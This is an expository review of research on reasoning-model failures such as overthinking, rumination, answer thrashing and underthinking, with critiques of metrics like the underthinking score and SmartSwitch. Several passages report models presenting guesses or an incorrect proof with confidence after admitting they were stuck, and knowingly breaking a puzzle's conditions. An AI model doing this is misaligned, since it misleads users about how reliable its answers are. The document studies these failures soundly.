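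So a calculator would prevent few of these losses. A second look at the image could cause some of them, since each new description is another chance to get it wrong. The logical category is harder to learn from because it includes contradictions, irrelevant detours and any revision without a visible reason. The judge also had to choose one of the three categories even when the case was unclear, and no category covered early answers that were right by luck.

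### Luck and noise

Lucky guesses can make the whole method overstate harmful overthinking. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random at each of the six cuts in a five-step trace. The chance that at least one of the first five answers is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and the last answer is wrong 75% of the time. The model would therefore show harmful overthinking on 57% of questions, even though every answer was a guess. Longer traces allow more lucky guesses, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, averaged 125 steps.

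Real models change their answers far less often than that. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used forced answers similarly, and on about half of the multiple-choice questions the model never changed the answer it gave without reasoning. On the others, it usually changed its answer only a few times, with long stretches in between. Fewer changes mean fewer chances to land on the correct answer by luck, though one chance can be enough when the model is unsure.

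Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found more reversals on free-form questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself. Among questions that a model answered correctly when its reasoning was cut off at some point, the final answer was wrong on 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. They suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting.

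A model can rarely guess a free-form answer blindly, so random choice among listed options can't explain most of the 24%. But the free-form and multiple-choice groups contain different questions, and difficulty alone can produce a gap of this size. On two multiple-choice tests, R1-VL ended with 80.3% right on AI2D and 58.5% right on the harder MMStar. Of the questions it had right at some cut, it lost about 9% on AI2D and 17% on MMStar, so the rate nearly doubled with no change of format. The free-form questions probably come mainly from the mathematics sets, which are harder still, so the comparison is weak evidence that the format itself makes models drift from correct answers. A fair test would give models the same questions with and without the options.

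Chance also affects both formats. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem whether it stops halfway or finishes, and the two answers are independent. It will be right halfway and wrong at the end in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of attempts. It will be wrong halfway and right at the end equally often, so the second half of the trace does no harm on average. The harmful overthinking rate includes these losses but not the matching gains.

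*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to subtract this kind of noise. Correct answers turned into wrong ones more often than random variation would predict, but the average excess was only 1.17%. The models and tests differ from those of Caldarella and colleagues, so this figure can't replace their 10% or 33%, but it suggests that much of what they count is ordinary variation in answers the model was never sure of. The paper also separates traces that lose the right answer for good from traces that alternate between right and wrong. Stopping before the model had a reliable answer was a more common cause of stopping-rule failures than either of these patterns.

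Caldarella and colleagues checked whether their results depend on details of the procedure by repeating the measurement for VL-Rethinker on MathVision with three random seeds, two wordings of the forcing sentence and two models to extract the answers. Questions that needed more steps in one run tended to need more in the others, and changing the wording made the most difference. This agreement would be surprising if the first correct answers were pure luck. But part of it may come from the many questions answered correctly at cut 0, where there is no trace yet, so a new seed for the trace can't change the result.

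Those cases also fit only loosely the description of a model that talks itself out of an answer. At cut 0 the model hasn't worked anything out, and it answers only because it is forced to. When the full trace then ends in a wrong answer, the model has lost a correct first guess, which is still a failure but not the same as solving the problem and then rejecting the solution. The rate is therefore better read as an upper limit on the damage from extra reasoning than as an estimate of it.

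No one could reach the accuracy in the "first correct cut" column in practice, because choosing the cut requires the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that does not need the key, which stops a trace once the answer has stayed the same for a few steps. It shortened traces but did not prevent the losses.

### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

Forced answers show that a trace has gone from right to wrong, but reveal little about what the model does in between. Marjanović and colleagues studied those steps by dividing R1's traces into cycles, each of which usually ends in a provisional answer. In the first cycle, the model breaks the problem down and reaches an answer. In later cycles, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", it reconsiders its earlier work.

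These later cycles take three forms. Some are long, and the model follows a new approach to the end. In others, it starts on a new idea and drops it. In the third kind, which the researchers call rumination, it returns to a formulation it has already examined. In the round-table problem, the model follows a new approach when it first fixes Pierre's seat, and ruminates when it returns to that approach in the thirteenth cycle and gets 240 again.

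The researchers applied this scheme to 400 traces, a hundred each from mathematics problems, questions with misleading background information, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled the traces and the researchers checked the labels. The first cycle was typically the longest. Later cycles usually got shorter, although a longer one appeared at irregular intervals, roughly every five cycles. The time spent stating the problem and making the final decision hardly varied between tasks, and nearly all of the difference in length came from reconsidering.

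To measure rumination, Marjanović and colleagues counted repeated sequences of five words. A text of 104 words contains 100 five-word sequences, and if 30 of them repeat earlier ones, the repetition rate is 30%. On MATH500, the repetition rate rose and the variety of words fell as problems got harder.

This is a crude measure of whether a model repeats its ideas. A model scores low if it redoes a calculation in different words, and high if it uses the same stock phrases for two different methods. Longer texts also have more room for repetition, and harder problems produce longer traces. But length can't be the only explanation, because the repetition rate across the four tasks didn't depend on how long the model reasoned.

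Repeated checking doesn't necessarily make an answer safer. Marjanović and colleagues compare the cycles to asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. That kind of vote works best when the attempts are independent, but in a single trace each cycle builds on all the text before it. R1 reached 240 twice and 720 once. Its second 240 repeated the mistake behind the first, so the majority was no evidence for 240.

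Incorrect traces were longer and more repetitive on average than correct ones. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The model may take a wrong approach early on and keep trying without ever finding the right one, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it after checking, and give a different one. They give an example of each. Only the second is harmful overthinking, and the averages don't show how common it is.

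More recent evidence suggests that many wrong traces never reach a right answer, or at least don't hold one for most of their length. *Concise-9B* (2026) looks for the point in a trace after which the answer no longer changes. In traces that ended correctly, 65–67% of the thinking came after that point, compared with 59% in traces that ended wrongly. In the wrong traces, the model had often settled on its answer before the halfway mark and spent the rest of the trace confirming it. Such a trace contains plenty of rumination, but cutting it short would not correct the answer.

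Not all reasoning models ruminate. Marjanović and colleagues later studied two more open models and found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons very differently.

Newer models can still get caught in loops. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trace in which the model was asked to prove an unprovable inequality. The model soon identified that the problem was missing information. It wrote several times that it was stuck, but continued. Eventually it settled on a trivial special case, went over that approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

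### Wavering between two answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also describes "answer thrashing", in which a model gives an answer it has already identified as wrong. In an example from training, the model correctly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but then writes 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects itself and writes 48 again. After many more reversals and a remark that a demon must have possessed it, the model multiplies out the equation once more, gets 24, and puts 48 in the answer box.

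The cause in this case was a faulty answer key. During training, Anthropic had rewarded the model for answering 48, so the model had learned a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted. Anthropic traced the output back through the network and found that an internal feature associated with saying "48" was already active while the model was processing the question. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, but did not see it in ordinary use during the pilot phase and didn't expect it to be common outside training.

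This trace would count as harmful overthinking under Caldarella and colleagues' definition, because the model would probably answer 24 if cut off just after the calculation, but its final answer is 48. Yet the extra reasoning did not introduce the error. The model was inclined towards 48 before it began reasoning, and might well have given that answer if forced to respond at the start. Only the reasoning produced the right answer, but it did not determine the model's final answer. H cannot distinguish this case from the bricks example, where a new mistake in the reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

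A few months later, Anthropic revised its explanation. In the training of Claude Mythos Preview, thrashing also occurred on things with no answer key, such as the names of variables in code. The model repeatedly wrote another name in place of the intended one. The company now thinks the broader cause is memorised sequences of text, which include memorised answers. It estimates that thrashing affected about 0.01% of training transcripts, a rate around 70% lower than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but occasionally it gives up and returns something empty, such as a list with no items.

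These rates are far lower than those in the tables above, but they measure something much narrower. In thrashing, the model openly struggles, recognising its mistake and repeating it. A trace in which the model calmly reinterprets the question and changes a right answer to a wrong one, as in the pens example, wouldn't count. The 0.01% figure is therefore little guide to how often Anthropic's models lose right answers in general.

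Wavering can also appear as doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying network, compares how often signs of anxiety and frustration appeared in several models' reasoning late in training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was prone to long stretches of anxious uncertainty. Mythos 5's reasoning was not, but it was more likely to contain short outbursts of frustration, often with swearing. Both patterns became less common as training went on. Anthropic is unsure of the root cause, and its graders scored the tone of the reasoning without measuring whether the doubt changed any answers.

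The same document describes another cause of similar failures. Anthropic wanted to prevent the model from helping competitors develop advanced language models, and at first did so by altering the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing, but these came from interference with the computation that produces the text rather than from a wrong label or a memorised answer. The launched version did not increase signs of distress, and Anthropic soon replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model.

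## Dropping a correct line of thought too early

A model that leaves a good approach too soon may never reach the right answer. This underthinking is harder to detect than a correct answer that the model reaches and then discards, because an unfinished approach has no result to compare with the answer key. In a January 2025 study later published at NeurIPS, Wang and colleagues had to find where a model changed its approach and then judge whether each abandoned approach could have succeeded.

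### Splitting a trace into thoughts

The researchers mainly used QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and AIME problems. They read some of QwQ's responses and collected expressions that tend to signal a new approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every response and classify each as a real change of direction or a habit of style. They counted the text between two real changes as one thought.

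On MATH500, models produced more thoughts on harder problems. Chen and colleagues found that the number of solutions fell slightly as difficulty rose, but they counted only passages that state an answer. Both results can be true if models abandon more approaches on harder problems before those approaches reach an answer.

On AIME 2024, the reasoning models used on average 225% more tokens and made 418% more switches between thoughts in wrong responses than in right ones. Two conventional models wrote about the same amount whether they were right or wrong.

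These averages don't show that switching causes errors. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model might be underthinking, where it finds a good approach but fails to stick with it, or it might instead not understand the problem and try one useless approach after another.

### Could the abandoned thought have worked?

To separate the two cases, the researchers used two smaller models trained on R1's outputs as judges. Each judge received the problem, one thought from the response and the correct answer. It had to check the thought, finish the reasoning if the thought could lead to that answer, and rate its confidence of solving the problem that way from 0 to 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

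By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and many of these thoughts came early in the trace. In more than half of the wrong responses, over 10% of the thoughts were correct.

The researchers tested the judges on the final thought in each of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems, using the final answer to determine whether that thought was correct. The judges accepted 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (83%) and rejected 45 of the 55 incorrect ones (82%).

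That is respectable for a single thought, but a wrong response contains many thoughts, and one mistaken acceptance is enough to put it in the 70%. If a response has six useless thoughts and the judges wrongly accept each with a probability of 10/55, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − (45/55)⁶, or 70%. For a response with 25 thoughts, like QwQ's in the paper's main example, it is over 99%. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, since a judge that gets a problem wrong may misjudge all the thoughts in the same direction. Still, judging errors could account for much of the reported 70%.

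The error rate may also be higher on early thoughts, which are often vague. In the main example, QwQ's first thought was that two equations resembled those of ellipses, centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11), and that their common points mattered. This was a sensible start, but most of the solution remained. A judge that has the answer and is good at mathematics may be able to finish from almost any sensible start. One of the judges, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved 61.4% of AIME 2024 attempts on its own, compared with QwQ's 38.3%, so QwQ could not necessarily complete an approach that the judge could.

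*SteadyThought* replaces the judge's opinion with a more direct test. It gives the model the question and one of its own thoughts, makes words like "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to produce, and lets the model continue until it gives an answer. A thought counts as promising only if the model's own continuation reaches the correct answer. The test can still overstate how much the thought helped. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, solved AIME 2024 problems from scratch in 62.1% of attempts, so it might often have succeeded whatever thought it started from. Running the same test without a thought would show how much the thought contributed.

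### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues also measure how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

Underthinking score = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in wrong response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought is correct, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response scores 0, because the model apparently never had a promising approach to abandon. In the main example, the first correct thought ends after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. The results below are percentages.

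| Test | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2 |
| MATH500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

R1 was more accurate on all three tests, but its wrong responses scored worse than QwQ's on the first two and much better on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1's training may suit AIME problems better. Part of the difference may simply be due to the small sample, since R1 got only 8 of the 30 AIME problems wrong.

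A later experiment in the same paper used 32 attempts per problem. R1's score averaged 14.6 over all responses, with right answers counted as zero. Since 26.2% of the responses were wrong, that is about 56 per wrong response rather than 37. The same calculation gives about 66 for QwQ. R1 still did better than QwQ on AIME, but by 10 points instead of 28.

The score also depends on the length of the response, which may have little to do with how the model treats its ideas. Two models might abandon the same good idea after 400 tokens and never return to it. If one gives a wrong answer at 800 tokens and the other at 8,000, the first scores 50 and the second scores 95.

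### A penalty for switching

If leaving good approaches too early causes wrong answers, making a model stay longer should improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with a thought-switching penalty, which changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens and requires no retraining:

ẑ(v) = z(v) − α, if v is a switching token and t < Ψ + β
ẑ(v) = z(v), otherwise

Here z(v) is the model's original score for token v, t is the current position in the text, and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The penalty has strength α and lasts for β tokens. The researchers tried different combinations of α and β on the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 and chose α = 3 and β = 600.

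Subtracting 3 from a token's score multiplies its odds by e⁻³, or about 0.05, at a temperature of 1. If "Alternatively" had a 30% chance of coming next, the penalty would reduce that to about 2%. The penalty no longer applies once a thought is 600 tokens long.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching tokens | Switching tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
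| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which supports the diagnosis. But the size of the gains doesn't match the size of the reductions in switching. QwQ gained 5.8 points on AIME 2024, where its switching tokens fell by only 14%, and 1.5 points on GPQA, where they fell by 65%. R1 also switched much less and gained one point, or about ten more correct answers in 960 attempts, which could easily be chance.

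The penalty didn't change QwQ's remaining failures much either. Its average underthinking score per wrong AIME response fell only from about 66 to 64. The average over all responses fell further, from 40.6 to 35.8, but that average falls automatically when more answers are right.

Simply asking R1 to persist didn't work. The researchers gave it a prompt with instructions that included completing every idea and not giving up halfway. The number of switching tokens fell from 13.8 to 12.0, but accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 72.4%.

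Other teams have since tried the penalty, with mixed results. *SteadyThought* tested it on AIME 2024 with eight attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, barely changed for Qwen3-32B (67.1% to 67.5%) and fell from 62.1% to 58.3% for Qwen3-8B. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the smallest R1 distillation improved from 17.8% to 24.4% on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version stayed at 44.4% on the same problems and fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems out of 30.

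These results suggest that premature switching hurts some models on some tests, but not that it is a general cause of wrong answers. They are also imperfect evidence about premature switching, because the penalty applies whether the current thought is promising or hopeless. The harm from keeping a model on bad ideas could cancel the gain from keeping it on good ones.

### Intervening only on promising thoughts

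A more selective method should avoid this problem. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) monitors the trace for expressions like "alternatively". When one appears, a process reward model (a separate model trained to score reasoning steps) rates the thought just before it. If the rating is above 0.7, the system deletes the start of the new thought, returns to the old one and inserts a prompt telling the model that the idea is promising and to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem.

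The reported gains are much larger than those from the penalty. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B, the successor to the QwQ preview model, rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. On AIME 2024, the smallest distillation rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. The same model scored 31.3% with the penalty and 29.0% with a prompt to explore each idea thoroughly.

Selection seems to matter. When the researchers inserted the prompt at every switch, still with a limit of three, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell slightly, from 20.0% to 18.9%. Selection with the best reward model gave an accuracy of 36.7%, but selection with three other reward models gave only 21.1% to 24.8%.

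However, the results also depend heavily on the exact rating threshold. These are the accuracies on AIME 2024:

| Model | No intervention | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
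| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

All five models improve at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.69 and 0.71, three do clearly worse than with no intervention, and the other two gain almost nothing. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should affect only the few thoughts rated in that range, so it is hard to see why it would turn a seven-point gain into a six-point loss.

The paper states that its accuracies are averages over 32 responses per question. But all ten AIME accuracies for SmartSwitch in its main results equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which would rarely happen with such averages. If these figures come from one response per problem, QwQ's drop between 0.70 and 0.71 is only four problems. The results are therefore weak evidence that abandoning good thoughts lowers models' accuracy by 10 or 20 points.

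SmartSwitch's measure of underthinking is also looser than Wang and colleagues'. It counts thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens, whether or not they were promising, so a model that drops a dead end after two lines would score badly.

### Hard problems and wrong turns

Hard problems could produce both frequent switching and wrong answers without one causing the other. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* by comparing reasoning traces for the same question. They generated 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked those in abandoned branches. In all ten models and on both tests, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong.

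The difficulty of the question therefore can't explain the whole pattern. It is still unclear whether abandoning steps causes failure, because an attempt that happens to start badly will probably contain more abandoned steps and be more likely to fail.

Feng and colleagues then removed a failed branch from traces that had ended in wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that failed attempts bias later reasoning even after the model has moved on. This explanation differs from Wang and colleagues'. If the abandoned branches had mainly been good ideas that needed more work, deleting them should not have helped much. The experiment suggests that some of the harm comes from bad ideas that stay in the text, because every later token depends on them.

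The timing of the changes matters too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examines backtracking in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. Backtracking here includes correcting a mistake as well as leaving an approach, and almost all traces contained some. On AIME 2024, the first moderate backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, the model backtracked in 4–5% of segments in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. A model can thus change direction early and still succeed, but clusters of late changes usually accompany failure. These figures combine easy and hard problems, so difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap.

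*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar contrast based on keywords. In correct traces, models abandoned fewer paths and wrote more between backtracks than in wrong ones.

### Puzzles with known dead ends

In all these studies, it is hard to tell whether an abandoned approach could have worked, but on some puzzles a program can determine this exactly. In the 24 Game, for instance, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, multiplying 8 by 3 gives 24, but that 24 can't be combined with the remaining 3 and 8 to make 24. Dividing 8 by 3 looks worse but leads to the solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model is therefore right to abandon the multiplication, but it is underthinking if it abandons the division.

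*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to Qwen3-8B's traces on the 24 Game, logic puzzles and planning problems. A language model translated each step into a standard operation, such as deriving a result or rejecting an assumption. A program then built a tree of everything Qwen3-8B had established and checked whether each branch could still lead to a correct solution.

In about half of the steps flagged as underthinking because they contained switching words, the model was leaving a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. On these puzzles, penalizing such words would therefore discourage justified switches about as often as premature ones. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' penalty has had mixed results elsewhere.

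Abandoning a live assumption used up many tokens but rarely decided whether the model got the answer right. When the model returned to the assumption, it had typically spent 21% of the trace's tokens elsewhere. It returned in between a fifth and seven tenths of cases, depending on the type of puzzle, and it often found another route to the answer. The odds of a wrong answer were only 7% higher for traces with such an abandonment than for other traces of the same length on the same task. The odds were almost three times as high for traces with a step that didn't follow from earlier results.

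Li and colleagues conclude that underthinking uses extra tokens but doesn't make answers less accurate. Their comparison may understate the harm because it controls for trace length. If abandoning a good branch makes a trace longer, and longer traces lead to more mistakes, then comparing only traces of similar length hides that part of the harm.

The labels are also uncertain, even though the puzzles can be checked exactly. Four researchers reviewed a sample of steps and confirmed underthinking in 32% of those the program had flagged and 27% of those flagged by switching words. The study covers a single family of models, and its method doesn't extend to open-ended mathematics, where no program can list every route to a solution.

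The main exception was that between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a complete, correct solution, which the model rarely returned to after starting another search. Li and colleagues classify this as underthinking, but it is closer to harmful overthinking as defined here. *Retro-Search* (2025) argues that both faults come from starting a new thought unnecessarily. A model can do this partway through an approach or after reaching an answer.

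*SteadyThought* offers some support for the view that premature switching mainly wastes tokens. The researchers trained models to prefer finishing a promising thought over the original, wandering continuation. After training, Qwen3-8B used 30% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, and its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 64.6%, or six more correct answers in 240 attempts. It could still leave a bad start, recovering 26.6% of the time when made to continue from a wrong first thought, compared with 23.5% before training.

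### Giving up in the middle of a trace

Sometimes a model gives up on a problem altogether. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on 594 word puzzles from a weekly American radio programme. The puzzles need only general knowledge, and their answers are hard to find but easy to check. R1 solved 36% of them and wrote "I give up" on 142, almost a quarter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved 45% and gave up on 18.

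The models still answered after giving up. Sometimes they gave an answer that was not in their reasoning. One puzzle asked for a five-letter word of two syllables that gains a syllable when its middle letter changes to the previous letter of the alphabet. R1 tried "cabin" and "bread", gave up, and then confidently presented "penne" and "penné", which it had never mentioned in its reasoning and which don't fit the rule. In other cases, the model knowingly broke a condition. Asked for an eight-letter word with an "i" in each of its three syllables but no "i" sound (the answer is "daiquiri"), R1 settled on "queueing", which it had called a stretch.

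Wang and colleagues regard giving up as a form of underthinking. That fits at least one of the puzzles, where the goal is to name a famous person with three names. The first and last letters of each name, taken in order, spell a European city and lake. R1 and Claude both correctly identified Lugano several times, but neither pursued it long enough to find the journalist Lulu Garcia-Navarro. R1 judged such a name unlikely, and Claude dropped the idea because there were too many names to search.

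The total of 142 doesn't distinguish such cases from ones in which R1 never had a useful idea. R1's difficulty was mostly in finding answers rather than in checking them. When Wu and colleagues gave it one correct and one incorrect response to the same puzzle, it chose the correct one 90% of the time, and 96% of the time on 69 puzzles that o1 had solved and R1 never had.

More persistence might not have helped much, though. R1's accuracy stopped improving well before 20,000 tokens, and beyond a certain length the models mostly repeated candidates they had already considered. Giving up at that point loses little, and presenting the resulting guess as a solution is the greater fault. Agents can also quit early, but unlike R1 here, they can test a doubtful idea by acting on it.

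## Whether longer reasoning causes the errors

Wrong answers usually have longer reasoning traces than right ones. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for a right one, depending on the benchmark, although the lengths overlapped a lot. This difference is a reason to make models think less only if the length causes the errors.

### Two explanations

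One explanation is that longer reasoning itself causes errors, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, pick up an irrelevant detail or abandon a correct answer. The other explanation is that confusion causes both the length and the error. The model misreads the question or starts on an approach that can't work, keeps writing because nothing works, and ends with a wrong answer.

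Under both explanations, long traces will be wrong more often than short ones, even among attempts at the same question. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by making a model think longer on randomly chosen attempts. The extra thinking should lower accuracy if length produces the errors, but should make no difference or even help if confusion does.

Suppose a model starts well on 70% of its attempts at a question. These attempts take 5,000 tokens, and 90% of them end in the right answer. The other 30% start badly, take 15,000 tokens and end in the right answer 20% of the time. Long attempts are then far less accurate than short ones. But if only 5% of the bad starts would have been right if stopped at 5,000 tokens, the extra 10,000 tokens made those attempts more accurate.

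### Short and long attempts at the same question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* samples 20 traces for each question and compares the shortest, the longest and a random one to rule out differences in question difficulty. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
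|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, the longest traces were again the worst. But the shortest traces were at most four points better than random ones, and for R1 they were slightly worse than random ones.

A trace that is short for its question can still be long in absolute terms. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 14,400 on the hardest third, with difficulty measured by how often a model solved each problem. A single token limit for all questions would therefore cut off many correct solutions to hard problems.

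The researchers turned their finding into a method for choosing an answer. The model starts k attempts in parallel, and the system stops them all once the first m have finished thinking. It then takes the most common answer among those m, breaking ties in favor of the shortest trace. With m = 1, the Nemotron model reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that an ordinary vote over all attempts needed. With m = 3, R1 was about 4% more accurate than an ordinary vote when both used an average of 100,000 tokens per question.

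This method works whichever explanation is true. In the invented example, the shortest of 20 attempts almost certainly started well, and the longest almost certainly started badly. Their accuracies would be 90% and 20%, even though the extra tokens did no harm. Length can predict errors without causing them, so the table doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors.

A training experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing cause, because the researchers chose which traces a model learned from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces for each question. The model trained on short traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics tests, compared with 56.0% for long traces and 56.3% for random ones. It also wrote 8% fewer tokens than the model trained on long traces. The difference in accuracy is small, and it may arise because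 shorter traces are more likely to be correct rather than because they are short.

*Re²* (2026) gives more direct evidence for confusion by looking at when an attempt goes wrong. Across 128 responses to each problem, longer responses were again less accurate. The researchers then had the model continue from the opening part of each response and compared its accuracy with that of fresh attempts. For most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped considerably after the first 20% of the text, so most of their length came after they had started to go wrong.

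*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 responses to questions about images by type of failure. Only reasoning failures came with much longer traces than correct answers. When a model misread the picture or lacked a fact, its trace was about as long as a correct one. That makes sense if models write more when they get stuck, since a model that misreads a picture may not notice anything wrong.

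Feng and colleagues suggest that length predicts errors mostly because longer traces contain more abandoned steps. Longer traces for the same question were less accurate for most of the models they tested, but the share of abandoned steps predicted errors more reliably. They then sampled 64 traces per question and selected one by each measure. Selecting the trace with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%, while selecting by length helped less.

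Deleting a failed branch improved accuracy, so both explanations may be partly right. In such a trace, the extra reasoning would do harm, but only because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

Length and error are also linked in models that weren't trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how well length separates right answers from wrong ones on MATH500. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, a score based on length ranks the right one higher about 87% of the time for reasoning models and 88% for conventional models. These pairs come from different questions, so difficulty accounts for part of the result.

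### Tasks on which more thinking hurts

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to influence the length of the reasoning themselves. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Inverse scaling" means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They used counting questions, grade predictions, logic puzzles and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model minds being shut down.

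The researchers ran each task in two main ways. In the controlled condition, the prompt gave the model a token budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096, along with a phrase like "think harder" and an order in capital letters to use the whole budget. OpenAI's models got a low, medium or high effort setting instead. The researchers compared average accuracy across budgets. In the natural condition, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking but mentioned no budget. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the five responses by length and compared average accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest.

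The counting questions are trivial but contain distractions. In Gema and colleagues' example, you have an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and you are asked how many fruits you have. The answer to all 2,500 questions is 2, and each includes one to five distracting statements about numbers.

With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both conditions. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest natural responses and 30% for its longest. In the traces, models often started on the distractions, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

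Pieces of Python code had a similar effect on Opus 4, whose accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled condition. o3 became more accurate on these questions with more reasoning, but was still less accurate than Opus 4 overall.

Some questions also imitated famous puzzles. One mentions a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with larger budgets. In their traces, they often named the paradox and applied its usual solution. Adding distractions helped, most of all for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. This suggests that the mistake came from a memorised solution, which longer reasoning gave the model room to carry out.

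In the third task, which used real data, the models predicted the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from information such as study hours, sleep and stress levels. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave them fairly sensible weight. With larger reasoning budgets, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and R1 also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four models showed no clear trend.

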